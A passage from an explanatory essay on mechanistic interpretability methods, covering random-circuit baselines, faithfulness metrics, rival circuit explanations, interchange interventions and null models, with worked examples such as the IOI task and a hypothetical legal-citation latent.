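The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the whole model's edges. The induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits containing 30% of the edges. Shi and colleagues conclude that the discovered circuits are "far from being random subnetworks".

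Beating a random circuit with 90% of the edges is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose a task depends on 50 edges, and a random circuit keeps each edge of the model with probability 0.9. The chance that it keeps all 50 is

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005

so nearly every random circuit will lack some of them, typically about five, and those edges will carry values from the wrong sentence. Shi and colleagues drew whole paths, so their probabilities were different, but they used the same reasoning to get more out of the test. If a circuit really is what the model needs for a task, a random circuit should match it about as often as it happens to contain it. The induction circuit fitted this prediction better than the docstring circuit did, even though the two had looked similar when compared only on faithfulness.

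*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) applied the sufficiency test to circuits from a new search method, with a lower bar of beating 80% of random circuits. It reports that the circuits met this bar against random circuits of up to about 60% of the model's size for IOI and greater-than, and 80% for docstring. The IOI circuit contained only 0.4% of the model's nodes. But the experiment repeated the random sampling only ten times. A circuit that is better than exactly 80% of random ones has an 11% chance of winning all ten comparisons, so even ten wins can't establish the claim at the usual 5% threshold. That would take fourteen wins out of fourteen.

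The second comparison reverses the procedure. If a circuit is responsible for a task, knocking it out should hurt performance more than knocking out a random circuit of the same size. All four circuits passed this test when the random ones came from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could include edges from the published one, the docstring circuit failed.

Shi and colleagues then made the random circuits larger, expecting that knocking them out would eventually do more damage than knocking out the published circuit. This never happened for IOI and greater-than, where even knocking out the entire model did less damage. Patching can produce this result. If every edge carries values from the sentence about Sarah and Jamie, the model favours neither Mary nor John, and the task score is about 0. If only the circuit's edges carry those values, the remaining components still process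 the original sentence and may shift the answer towards "John". The score could then be −1, which is further than 0 from the normal score of 4.

The effect vanished when Shi and colleagues set the missing values to zero instead of patching them, so it depended on the knock-out method as well as the circuit. Also, if all of a circuit's edges are essential, knocking out a random circuit that includes just one of them may do as much damage as knocking out the whole circuit. Shi and colleagues conclude that knock-out damage is not enough to judge a circuit by.

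The comparison can still be informative when the difference is large. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the parts of four language models used to distinguish living from non-living things. Removing the selected circuit reduced accuracy to between 2% and 11%, while removing the alternative sets of parts left it at 80% or more.

### Seventy-five circuits that won every time

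By 2026 some researchers were routinely using random subgraphs as a check. *MechRL* (2026), for example, replaces each circuit with a random one of the same size to test whether it matters which edges the circuit contains or only how many.

Makou and colleagues ran the largest such comparison described here. In their copying task, the prompt contains five random words, a sixth word, ten distractors and then the first five words again, and the model should produce the sixth word. They used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, varying how common the words were. For each circuit, they drew 100 random sets with the same number of edges. Every circuit beat all 100 of its random sets.

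With only 100 draws, no single circuit could reach the p-value below 0.0007 that the Bonferroni correction requires for 75 tests. But if the circuits were no better than random, we would expect fewer than one of the 75 to come first, so the overall result is not due to chance.

The random sets were easy to beat, because Makou and colleagues drew each edge separately and did not require the edges to connect. Copying in a transformer usually takes at least two attention heads working in sequence: one notes which word came before each position, and another uses this to find the earlier passage. Information must therefore cross at least three edges, from the input to the first head, from there to the second, and on to the output. The circuits in the largest model contained about 2.8% of its edges. A random set of that size keeps any particular three-edge route with probability

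0.028³ ≈ 0.00002

Many paths are possible, but most random sets will contain few complete paths that are useful for copying. Shi and colleagues avoided this problem by building their random circuits from complete paths.

Makou and colleagues also used random edges in a harder test. They started with the edges shared by the circuits for all word frequencies, then added the edges found for only one frequency. This raised accuracy by 12 to 76 percentage points, depending on the model, while adding the same number of random edges raised it by only 1 to 3 points. Because the random edges were added to a core that already partly worked, this is better evidence that ACDC had selected useful edges. The frequency-specific edges helped almost as much with other word frequencies, which suggests that they were not specialised and that several different circuits can perform the same task.

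The method of scoring can make a circuit look better than it is. Many studies score leniently, keeping every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. In Makou's experiments, this raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over strict scoring, which keeps only the selected edges. Lenient scoring would also help the random sets. The largest model has 409 components that send information, counting the input, and a random set of about 2,100 edges would include at least one edge from roughly nine tenths of them, so lenient scoring would keep most of the model. Using lenient scoring for the circuit and strict scoring for the random sets would therefore exaggerate the difference between them.

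### How circuit size reversed a comparison

Mahale compared circuits with random ones on a different measure, how much the conclusion depends on the analyst's choices. The EU AI Act requires companies to document how high-risk AI systems work, and Mahale asks whether two competent analysts studying the same system would submit compatible descriptions.

The study ran 15,840 versions of a circuit search for the IOI task in GPT-2 small. The versions differed in seven choices, such as how to replace missing values and how to measure faithfulness, and every option came from published software. In 7,561 versions, the search produced a circuit that met the chosen threshold. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim about where the behaviour is located and how widely it is spread. The most common claim (41% of the total) was that the behaviour involved many components, mainly in the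 early layers. The next most common (28%) was that it involved a few components, mainly in the late layers.

The flip rate is the probability that two different versions lead to different claims:

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

where N is the number of versions and each *n* is the number of versions that led to one particular claim. If six analyses out of ten point to the early layers and four to the late layers, F = 1 − (30 + 12)/90 = 0.53.

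Mahale matched every circuit with a random one of the same size and repeated this 1,000 times. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size with each other, the discovered circuits gave more consistent conclusions than the random ones, with flip rates of 0.27 and 0.42. The discovered circuits seemed less consistent, at 0.73 against 0.68, when the comparisons also included circuits of different sizes.

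The two sets of circuits had the same sizes. Pooling the sizes caused the problem, because about four fifths of all pairs consist of circuits with different sizes. A random circuit with 1,000 edges or more touches all 156 components of the model, so it always leads to the same claim. About 45% of the circuits were that large, so one random pair in five agreed automatically. Discovered circuits with 1,000 or 2,000 edges are less evenly spread, and the claims based on them still varied. The table shows the flip rates for some sizes.

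| Edges in circuit | Discovered circuits | Random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 500 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 0.57 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

Even the comparison at equal size combines opposite results. More than half of the equal-sized pairs are circuits with only ten edges, and at that size the discovered circuits are clearly more consistent. From 500 to 2,000 edges, the random circuits are more consistent. But a low flip rate is not a sign of quality for large circuits, because a program that printed the same claim for every network would have a flip rate of zero. Losing to the random baseline on this measure is therefore weak evidence against a large circuit.

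Mahale describes the discovered circuits as carrying information but still too unstable for official documentation. That conclusion doesn't depend on the random baseline, because a flip rate of 0.27 is a lot of disagreement among analysts who studied the same model. The study covers only one model and one task, so the results may differ for others.

### How hard is it to beat a random subgraph?

In a large network, almost any sensible selection of edges will beat a random one. Two random circuits of 200 edges in GPT-2 small have on average

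200 × 200 / 32,491 ≈ 1.2

edges in common. Mahale's discovered circuits overlapped about 45 times as much as random circuits of this typical size would, and yet the median pair shared only 4% of its edges. Mahale remarks that beating chance at this scale is not evidence of much.

The test can be harder to pass in a small network. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studied a transformer with 16 attention heads that recognises sprays of particles produced by top quarks. The proposed circuit has six heads and scored 0.953, compared with 0.979 for the full model and 0.5 for guessing. Of 200 random sets of six heads, eight did at least as well. The Monte Carlo formula gives p = 9/201, or about 0.045, so the circuit only just passes at the usual 0.05 threshold.

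There are 8,008 ways to choose six heads from 16, and if the sample is representative, about 320 of them would equal or beat the circuit. The paper argues that its circuit also has a clear structure, in which some heads gather information and others relay or read it, and that random sets generally lack one. Checking this would require searching equally hard for such a structure in the eight random sets that did at least as well.

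Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a more demanding comparison in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. They replaced some of the edges in published circuits with the same number of random edges from outside the circuit. The table shows how often, in percent, the resulting circuits gave the same answer as the full model on IOI and a valid year on the greater-than task.

| Edges swapped | IOI | Greater-than |
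|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0 | 99.7 |
| 5% | 94.7 | 95.7 |
| 10% | 87.0 | 93.4 |
| 20% | 66.2 | 78.5 |
| 50% | 53.0 | 55.7 |
| 75% | 47.7 | 53.7 |

These results support the published circuits, since replacing a fifth of their edges at random makes them much worse. Shi and colleagues could safely remove a fifth of the IOI circuit because they chose the least important edges. But an IOI circuit with 96 wrong edges out of 963 still agreed with the model 87% of the time, and would probably beat any fully random circuit of its size. Beating random circuits is therefore weak evidence that any particular edge is right. It can also be weak evidence for the whole circuit. In one artificial benchmark model, swapping three quarters of the edges lowered agreement only from 97% to 90%, so almost any circuit would have scored well.

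The choice of test statistic also affects which circuit scores better. Geng and colleagues compared the published IOI circuit with 30 versions in which they swapped 5% of the edges. The circuit with the worse agreement scored higher on faithfulness in 25 of the 30 comparisons when they replaced missing values with averages, but in only two when they used values from other sentences. Their measure of agreement also uses values from other sentences, so it suits the second method better, but the ranking changes too much with the replacement method to be a property of the circuits alone.

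Random circuits are also at a disadvantage because nobody has searched for them. ACDC tests each edge and keeps those that help, while a random circuit is drawn only once. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) describes earlier work in which researchers removed connections from untrained networks and found subnetworks that performed about as well as fully trained ones. Other researchers found the same in transformers. A thorough search can therefore produce a working circuit that training did not build.

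Those searches looked for parts that do a task well. A search for a faithful circuit has less freedom, because the circuit must reproduce the network's own answers, and an untrained network has no skill to reproduce. The risk is greatest when researchers select circuits by accuracy on the task. They could measure this risk by running the same search on a task with shuffled answers, then checking the resulting circuit's accuracy on both the examples used in the search and new ones.

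## Can an explanation pass its tests and still be wrong?

If a circuit beats every random circuit, its parts matter to the task, but the circuit may still be a poor account of how the network works. A different circuit might pass the same tests equally well, or the test might change how the network behaves, and random baselines reveal only some of these errors.

### Two routes to one answer

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates the problem with a network small enough to check by hand. The input X is 0 or 1. Two nodes, A and B, each copy the input, and the output Y is 1 if at least one of them is 1:

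A = X

B = X

Y = A or B

So Y always equals X. There are four possible circuits: A alone, B alone, both nodes, or neither. To test a circuit, we set every node outside it to 0 and compare its output with the full network's. With A alone, B is 0, so Y = A = X, which is always right. The same is true of B alone, and both nodes together are also always right. The empty circuit always outputs 0, so it is wrong whenever X = 1. If that happens with probability p, its error is p and the other three circuits have zero error.

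Faithfulness therefore doesn't distinguish between {A}, {B} and {A, B}. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out {A, B}, the only one that includes both routes, and leaves a tie between {A} and {B}. No rule that treats the two nodes alike can break this tie, because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged.

The choice matters to anyone who wants to change the network. Suppose Y = 1 means a model complies with a harmful request. An engineer who trusts the circuit {A} would disable A and expect the model to refuse, but the model would still comply through B.

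We can distinguish the circuits by setting A by hand while keeping the input the same. A circuit that leaves out a node implies that changing that node has no effect. The table compares each circuit's output with the full network's.

| Input | Value of A | Full network | {A} | {B} | {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | Normal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 1 | Normal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0 | Set to 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 |
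| X = 1 | Set to 0 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 |

Only {A, B} is always right, so these extra tests make the explanation identifiable. In general, adding tests can only shrink the set of explanations that pass them all.

A comparison with random circuits would not have revealed the problem. If A and B were in a network with 1,000 other nodes that have no effect on Y, only 2 of the 1,002 single-node circuits would be faithful. {A} would therefore beat nearly any sample of random circuits of its size, even though it leaves out half the mechanism.

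*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination, meaning that several pathways are each sufficient for the same behaviour. It also happens in language models, where disabling a component sometimes changes nothing because other components compensate. Researchers call this the hydra effect. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which nodes to set, and a backup pathway may work only in some contexts.

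### Every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the rival explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 computed XOR perfectly.

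Next, they looked for ways to interpret each circuit as a series of logic gates. XOR can be expressed as "either but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". A single unit may also fit more than one interpretation. Suppose its activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. The unit computes OR if we count any value above 0.3 as "on", and AND if we count only values above 0.7. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

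Some of this variety may be trivial. If six connections make no difference, one perfect circuit becomes 64, because each connection can be included or left out. But the interpretations also differ on what the units compute, and Méloux and colleagues found that preferring sparse circuits still left more than one explanation.

The median number of explanations rose from 38 in networks with two units in each hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, so networks trained on more tasks may have fewer competing explanations. This is one reason not to extrapolate these counts to language models. Still, the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 valid circuits.

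### Twenty circuits for "Mary"

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for different circuits in GPT-2 small that do the same task. Their program finds one circuit for the IOI task (choosing "Mary" or "John"), then searches again with a penalty for reusing its edges. They set values from outside each circuit to zero, so the rest of the model couldn't contribute. Two of the circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both scored 100% but shared only 96 edges. Two random circuits of those sizes would share about 46.

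Twenty circuits found with this penalty had an average accuracy of 99.6%, and only 11 edges appeared in all of them. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has no single privileged mechanism for the task, although they still consider each circuit causally relevant. But the small overlap is misleading, because the 11 shared edges scored over 90% by themselves, and three of them alone scored 86.7%.

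The three edges run from the input to the first MLP, from there to an attention head in a late layer, and from the head to the output. With nothing to direct its attention, the head gives every word equal weight. If it lowers a name's score each time the name appears, "John", which appears twice, will lose more than "Mary". The circuit could then usually produce the right answer just by counting names. This may have little to do with how the head behaves when the rest of the model is running.

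Removing any one of these edges from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or more, while removing any two lowered it to about 31%. A researcher who tested the edges one at a time would therefore conclude that the model needs none of them.

Chen and colleagues argue that even these three edges are not essential. They split the sentences by whether the answer is the first or second name, and found good circuits for each group that avoid all three edges. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each group is easier than the whole task. A circuit that always copied the first name would get a perfect score on one group without detecting which name is repeated.

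Circuits agreed more when they had to reproduce more of the model's behaviour, since stricter tests left fewer ways to pass, as in the two-node example. Chen and colleagues ran another search method, Edge Pruning, with two goals. When a circuit only had to score the right name above the wrong one, the least similar pair of circuits shared 6.4% of their combined edges. When it had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word, the least similar pair shared 34%.

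How similar two circuits seem also depends on which parts are compared. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) studied transformers that choose the next step of a proof, comparing circuits from an ordinary model with circuits from one that had 75% of its weights fixed at zero. The circuits' connections sometimes overlapped about as much as those of random circuits, while their ten highest-scoring attention heads overlapped heavily. But some heads had equal scores, and the program always broke these ties the same way. When Sheng and Fu broke them at random, the overlap between heads fell sharply.

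A network can also have several circuits for a task because it handles different sentences in different ways. Wu and colleagues extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences that test subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups depending on the sentence's wording, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. Both kinds of circuit may be correct, but it would be wrong to call either one *the* circuit for agreement. In one case, they patched a circuit they had found on another sentence, aiming to encourage plural verbs, but the model favoured singular verbs instead.

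Some apparent failures come only from how faithfulness is calculated. It is the change in the circuit's score divided by the change in the model's, so it can be extreme when the model's score hardly changes. If corrupting a sentence changes the model's score by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, the faithfulness is 21 instead of the ideal 1, although the two changes differ by only 0.2. Wu and colleagues found that extremely poor scores on single sentences usually arise this way.

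### When the worse circuit gets the better score

Rival circuits are a bigger problem because faithfulness doesn't reliably pick the best one. Geng and colleagues tested this on circuits that four search methods found for tasks in pretrained language models. They compared circuits of equal size, and in most tasks counted a circuit as better if it gave the full model's answer on more new prompts. When they replaced missing values with values from other sentences, the worse circuit scored as more faithful in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the search method.

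Most of these mistakes are small. The circuit ranked higher was on average only one or two percentage points worse, and with 100 test prompts, a single prompt accounts for one point, so some of the mistakes may be noise. Results were much worse when Geng and colleagues replaced missing values with zeros. Among altered versions of the greater-than circuit, the worse one was then ranked higher in 53.4% of pairs, and it was worse by an average of 25.5 points.

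They also used ten benchmark models whose correct circuits are known. In one model, with missing values set to zero, the score ranked an altered circuit above the correct one in 72% of comparisons. In those cases, the altered circuits agreed with the model less often than the correct one did, by an average of 61 points. A researcher who did not know the correct circuit would have had good reason to report a wrong one.

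Geng and colleagues suspected that replacing the values outside a circuit changes the inputs to the circuit's own parts, so the score partly measures how well the circuit works on unusual inputs. To test this, they searched 100 wrongly ranked pairs for a set of the model's original values that would correct the ranking when restored. They found one for 96 pairs, and it worked on new prompts as well as those used in the search. This supports their explanation, but the search could try up to 50 sets of values for each pair. The result would be more convincing if the same search rarely spoiled a correct ranking.

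### Testing an algorithm by swapping its variables

A stricter test, the interchange intervention, also changes values inside the proposed explanation. It starts with an algorithm that the network might be using. For the "Mary" task, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used an algorithm with one internal variable, which records whether the repeated name came first or second. The algorithm answers with the other name. To check whether certain activations hold this variable, a researcher patches them from a source sentence into a base sentence. For example, the source could be "When Sarah and Jamie went to the shop, Sarah gave a drink to", where the repeated name comes first, and the base could be "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where it comes second. The researcher then makes the same swap in the algorithm, which sets its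 variable to "first", so it answers with the base sentence's second name, "John".

The network passes if it answers "John" too. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. If they agree on every permitted swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler description that also predicts the effects of interventions. In the two-node network, copying A's value from a run with X = 1 into a run with X = 0 is an interchange intervention, and it rules out {B}.

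A network may spread one variable over many units. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes a method for this case called distributed alignment search (DAS). It learns a rotation of the activations and assigns the variable to a few of the rotated coordinates. *Parasite Features* (2026) uses a more general idea, an alignment map φ, which is a learned function that converts activations into new variables and can be reversed without loss. The researcher swaps some of the new variables and then converts the result back:

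new activations = φ⁻¹(φ(base) with some variables taken from φ(source))

Interchange interventions may still not single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on their XOR network, and both matched it perfectly, in a total of 159 different versions.

### An alignment map that learns the task

Sutter and colleagues proved that the test means nothing if φ can be any reversible function. Any algorithm for a task then matches any network, under five assumptions:

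- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinite, as texts do.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- At every layer, some set of activations would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

φ can act roughly like a lookup table. The activations still identify the input exactly, so φ can be built to supply whatever activations produce the algorithm's answer after each swap. Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting.

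Their experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. With an eight-layer neural network as φ, the "Mary" algorithm matched Pythia models with random weights on 100% of swaps. When φ was limited to rotating the activations, the match was nearly perfect only in a fully trained model. During training, it improved roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

The random models could not do the task, so the more powerful φ must have learned it from its own training examples, much as Hewitt and Liang's large probe memorised random labels. This φ also failed on test sentences with names that were not in its training examples, which suggests that it had learned about particular names.

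The theorem guarantees that a suitable φ exists, but not that anyone can find it. In another task, a network had to judge whether two pairs of items were both equal or both unequal. One proposed algorithm, which stored the first item and did all the comparisons later, matched the network on only about 50% of swaps with every kind of φ tested. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of φ.

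An obvious reply is to restrict the map. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects the theorem to triviality arguments in philosophy, which hold that almost any physical system performs any computation if we can describe its states freely enough. It discusses whether to allow only a narrower class of transformations. Sutter and colleagues recommend a linear φ, such as a rotation, when there is reason to believe the network represents the variable linearly.

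This is sensible, but it assumes part of what the researcher may be trying to discover. If the network represents the variable in a more complicated way, a rotation will not find it. Without a reason to assume linearity, the researcher has to balance the simplicity of φ against its accuracy, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to do so.

### A pathway the network was not using

Even a single direction can mislead. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, studied patches that copy only the part of an activation along a direction v of length 1:

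patched = base + (p_source − p_base) × v

Here p is how far an activation extends along v. A hypothetical layer with two units shows what can go wrong. One unit is 1 when the repeated name comes first and −1 when it comes second, but no later part of the network uses it. The other is always 0, but the network's answer would change if it rose to 1. Neither unit affects the network's normal answers.

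Now patch along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2, from a source with activations (1, 0) into a base with activations (−1, 0). The source extends 1/√2 along v and the base −1/√2, so the difference is √2 and

patched = (−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The second unit is now 1, so the answer changes. If the source and base have the same name order, the patch does nothing. The direction therefore seems to carry the name order, but the patch has taken information from a unit that doesn't affect the output and used it to activate a dormant pathway. Copying both units in full would give (1, 0), which leaves the answer unchanged and reveals the mistake.

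Makelov and colleagues found this effect in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small and compared it with a direction in the running total that all later components read. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". A reduction above 100% means the patch reversed the average preference.

| What they patched | MLP layer | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
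| The same direction without its unread part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations | −8% | 123.6% |

The three results agree for the running total, which is good evidence that its direction carries the name order. In the MLP layer, most of the effect depended on activations that later layers do not read, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the preference for "Mary".

The same thing happened with facts in GPT-2 XL, a larger model. Patching along one direction could change the location the model gave for the Eiffel Tower, even in layers where patching the whole MLP had little effect. Makelov and colleagues think this may explain why researchers can edit a fact by changing a layer that does not store it.

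In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They also attribute the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues add that DAS explanations are still useful for predicting and controlling a model. That is a good defence if the goal is to steer the model, provided the patch also works on new prompts. It doesn't support the claim that the MLP layer carries the name order in normal use. If it did carry the name order, patching the whole layer should have changed the answer.

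### Which errors would a random baseline catch?

Some of these errors would show up in a random baseline, but others need a different kind of test.

| Error | Random baseline that would catch it | Other test |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment map learns the task | The same search on an untrained network | Sentences with new names |
| A patch activates a dormant pathway | The same search with one layer randomised | Patching the whole layer |
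| Several circuits are equally faithful | None | Setting single nodes, or matching more of the model's behaviour |
| A circuit applies to only some wordings | None | New wordings |
| The score prefers a worse circuit | None | Networks with known mechanisms |

A powerful alignment map matches an untrained network just as well as a trained one, so comparing the two reveals the problem. The same baseline might miss a dormant pathway, because the later layers of a fully random network have not learned to respond to name order. The patch would probably fail there, making the trained network's result look genuine. Makelov and colleagues instead randomized only the MLP layer's weights and left the rest of the model trained. They could still find a direction with a stronger effect than the original.

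Comparing a circuit with random ones doesn't help choose between equally faithful explanations, because faithful rivals are so rare that a random sample will almost never contain one. The comparison also can't correct a flawed score, since it applies the same score to the proposed circuit and the random ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise distinguishes identifiability problems from errors that null models and better statistics can fix.

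Researchers can expose a bad score by testing it on networks with known mechanisms, but the benchmark models are small and partly artificial. Their builders gave each one an intended circuit, so we can't use them to estimate how often an ordinary language model has several circuits.

Predictions about new cases are easier to test, since nobody needs to know the mechanism beforehand. But the new cases have to be ones where the explanations predict different results. In the two-node network, {A} will predict the output correctly for any number of new inputs but fail when someone sets A to 0 while X is 1.

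## Which random baseline does a claim need, and when does it need none?

A random baseline can test only claims about the structure that its null model removes. An untrained network lacks what training produced, so comparing a trained network with it can show whether a feature depends on training, but not whether the heads in a published circuit matter more than other heads, since training has shaped none of the untrained network's heads. The table lists the main baselines, most of which appear in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* or in the experiments by Heap and colleagues.

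| Null model | What it keeps | What it destroys | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh random weights | The architecture, the text and a consistent embedding for each token | Everything training did | Would a network that has learned nothing give this result? |
| Random weights of matched size | The same, plus the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix | Everything else in the weights | Does the result need more than weights of the right size? |
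| Random layers above trained embeddings | What training stored about single tokens | What the layers learned to do with them | Do the layers add anything to the embeddings? |
| One block with new random weights | The rest of the trained network | What that block learned | Does the result depend on this block? |
| Random rotation of the activations | All the information and all the distances | The special role of single units | Would other directions do as well? |
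| Shuffled labels | The activations and the number of examples with each label | The link between them | Could this search find a match by chance? |
| Early checkpoint | What the network had learned by then | Later learning | Did later training produce this? |
| Random circuits or latents of the same size | The trained network and the number of parts | The choice of parts | Does it matter which parts? |

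Some of these null models cannot test some claims at all. A linear probe bases its prediction on w · x, where *x* is the list of activations and *w* is a list of weights. If someone rotates the activations by R, a new probe can rotate its weights in the same way, and

(Rw) · (Rx) = w · x

so it makes exactly the same predictions. No linear probe can beat this baseline, however much the network has learned. Rotation is better suited to claims about single neurons, as in the experiment by Bau and colleagues.

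An early checkpoint is a useful baseline only if it predates the feature. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, tracked attention heads that attend to the preceding token across nine training runs of each of four Pythia models. These heads emerged around step 1,000 of 143,000. Comparing the trained model with a checkpoint from step 500 would suggest that the heads depend on training, but a checkpoint from step 2,000 would suggest that they don't, because it would already contain them.

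One way to choose a null model is to think of the most boring explanation for the result. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda writes in *My research process key mindsets truth seeking* that he often dismisses a paper because he sees a simple, boring explanation that its authors did not test. If the boring explanation is that a latent detects a single word, the null model should keep the words. If the explanation is that someone searched through 30,000 latents, the null model should repeat the search.

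### A latent for legal citations

Suppose one of the 32,768 latents in a researcher's SAE is active on strings such as "347 U.S. 483 (1954)", the citation for Brown v. Board of Education. When the researcher switches the latent off, the model seems more likely to give only the name of a case. The researcher wants to claim that the latent detects legal citations and drives the model's citation style. Most readers will also assume that the model learned this in training, so there are three claims to test.

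Before running the tests, the researcher writes down the data, statistics, null models and numbers of draws. The latent came from a search of 100 passages, half with legal citations and half with lookalikes such as "the U.S. won 113–98 (1954)". Another 2,000 passages, split the same way, remain unused until the tests. With three tests, the Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.05/3, or 1/60.

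For detection, the statistic is the probability that the latent is more active on a random citation than on a random lookalike. Guessing gives 0.5. For the null model, the researcher shuffles the labels of the 100 search passages 999 times and each time records the best score of any latent in the dictionary, because the original search covered every latent. If the latents were 32,768 independent columns of random numbers, the best one would typically score about 0.73. A score of 0.70 would therefore be unremarkable, even though it would be more than three standard deviations above guessing for a latent chosen in advance. The 2,000 new passages then give a fair estimate of how well the latent detects citations, because they weren't used to choose it.

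To test whether the detector depends on training, the researcher creates 59 networks with random weights of matched size and trains an SAE on each. For each SAE, they pick the best latent on the search passages and score it on the new ones, so every random network gets the same search as the trained one. The smallest possible p-value is 1/60, which requires the trained network to beat all 59. The researcher also decides in advance that an advantage of less than 0.05 over the average random network is too small to matter.

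To test whether a latent controls citation style, the researcher has the model answer 200 questions about court cases, once with the latent on and once with it off. The statistic is the drop in the share of answers that contain a full citation. The null model is a random choice among latents in the same dictionary that are about as active on these questions and add about as much to the activations. Without this matching, most of the random latents would be inactive, so switching them off would change nothing and the test would be too easy. The researcher draws 199 matched latents, and the citation latent passes if at most two of them have at least as large an effect. The researcher also counts other legal terms in the answers. If these become rarer too, the latent may affect how legal the text sounds, and "citation style" would be the wrong label.

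| Detection | Training | Style | What the researcher can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | Either | Fail | Nothing yet about citations |
| Fail | Either | Pass | The latent affects citation style, but may not detect citations |
| Pass | Fail | Fail | The latent tracks citations in text like this |
| Pass | Fail | Pass | The latent tracks citations and affects their style, but the tracking may not depend on training |
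| Pass | Pass | Fail | Training improved the detector, but it may not affect style |
| Pass | Pass | Pass | The whole claim, for this model and questions like these |

Even if this latent passed all three tests, it might not be the only one that affects citation style. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, make a similar distinction for experiments on refusal. If changing some activations changes how often a model refuses requests, researchers can claim that effect under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found the refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training).

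### Looking for many latents at once

A researcher who wants a list of every latent connected with citations has 32,768 tests to run. The Bonferroni threshold would be 0.05/32,768, which takes at least 655,359 draws to reach. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) instead uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the false discovery rate. The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

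pₖ ≤ k × q / m

where pₖ is the k-th smallest p-value, m is the number of tests and q is the share of false positives one will accept. The researcher then reports the first k results. With q = 0.1 and 100 strongly connected latents, the threshold would be about 0.0003, and 3,300 draws would be enough.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used a method that needs no repeated shuffling. It creates a "knockoff" of each latent, an artificial variable with the same correlations with the other latents but no connection of its own to the label. A single classifier then learns to predict the label from the latents and their knockoffs together. The statistic for each latent is

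W = |weight of the latent| − |weight of its knockoff|

If a latent adds no information for the classifier beyond what the other latents provide, its W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of latents with W below −t is therefore an estimate of how many latents with W above t are false positives.

Enkhbayar used this method to test 512 latents from a small Pythia model for a connection with sentiment in 4,096 sentences from film reviews. At a false discovery rate of 10%, 129 latents passed. The method requires (1 + the number of latents equally far below zero)/129 to be at most 0.1, so there could be no more than 11 such latents. The guarantee depends on how well the knockoffs imitate the latents. Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs from a bell-curve model, which poorly describes a latent that is exactly zero on most inputs. The method also tests only the connection with sentiment,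 so it cannot show that the connection depends on training or that the model uses it.

### Should researchers have to report a baseline?

The main argument for a requirement is that untrained networks and random parts have so often produced results that looked like discoveries. Heap and colleagues argue that without such baselines it is difficult to attribute a feature to learning with any confidence. They recommend making random baselines routine and also measuring how abstract the latents are. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a fuller workflow:

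1. Specify the behaviour and the inputs, the questions an explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation allowed and the measure of error.
2. Report how much error remains in the chosen explanation.
3. Work out whether the evidence singles out one explanation, and if not, report the whole set that fits.
4. Measure how much the result varies with the random seed, the data, the checkpoint, the intervention and the analysis.
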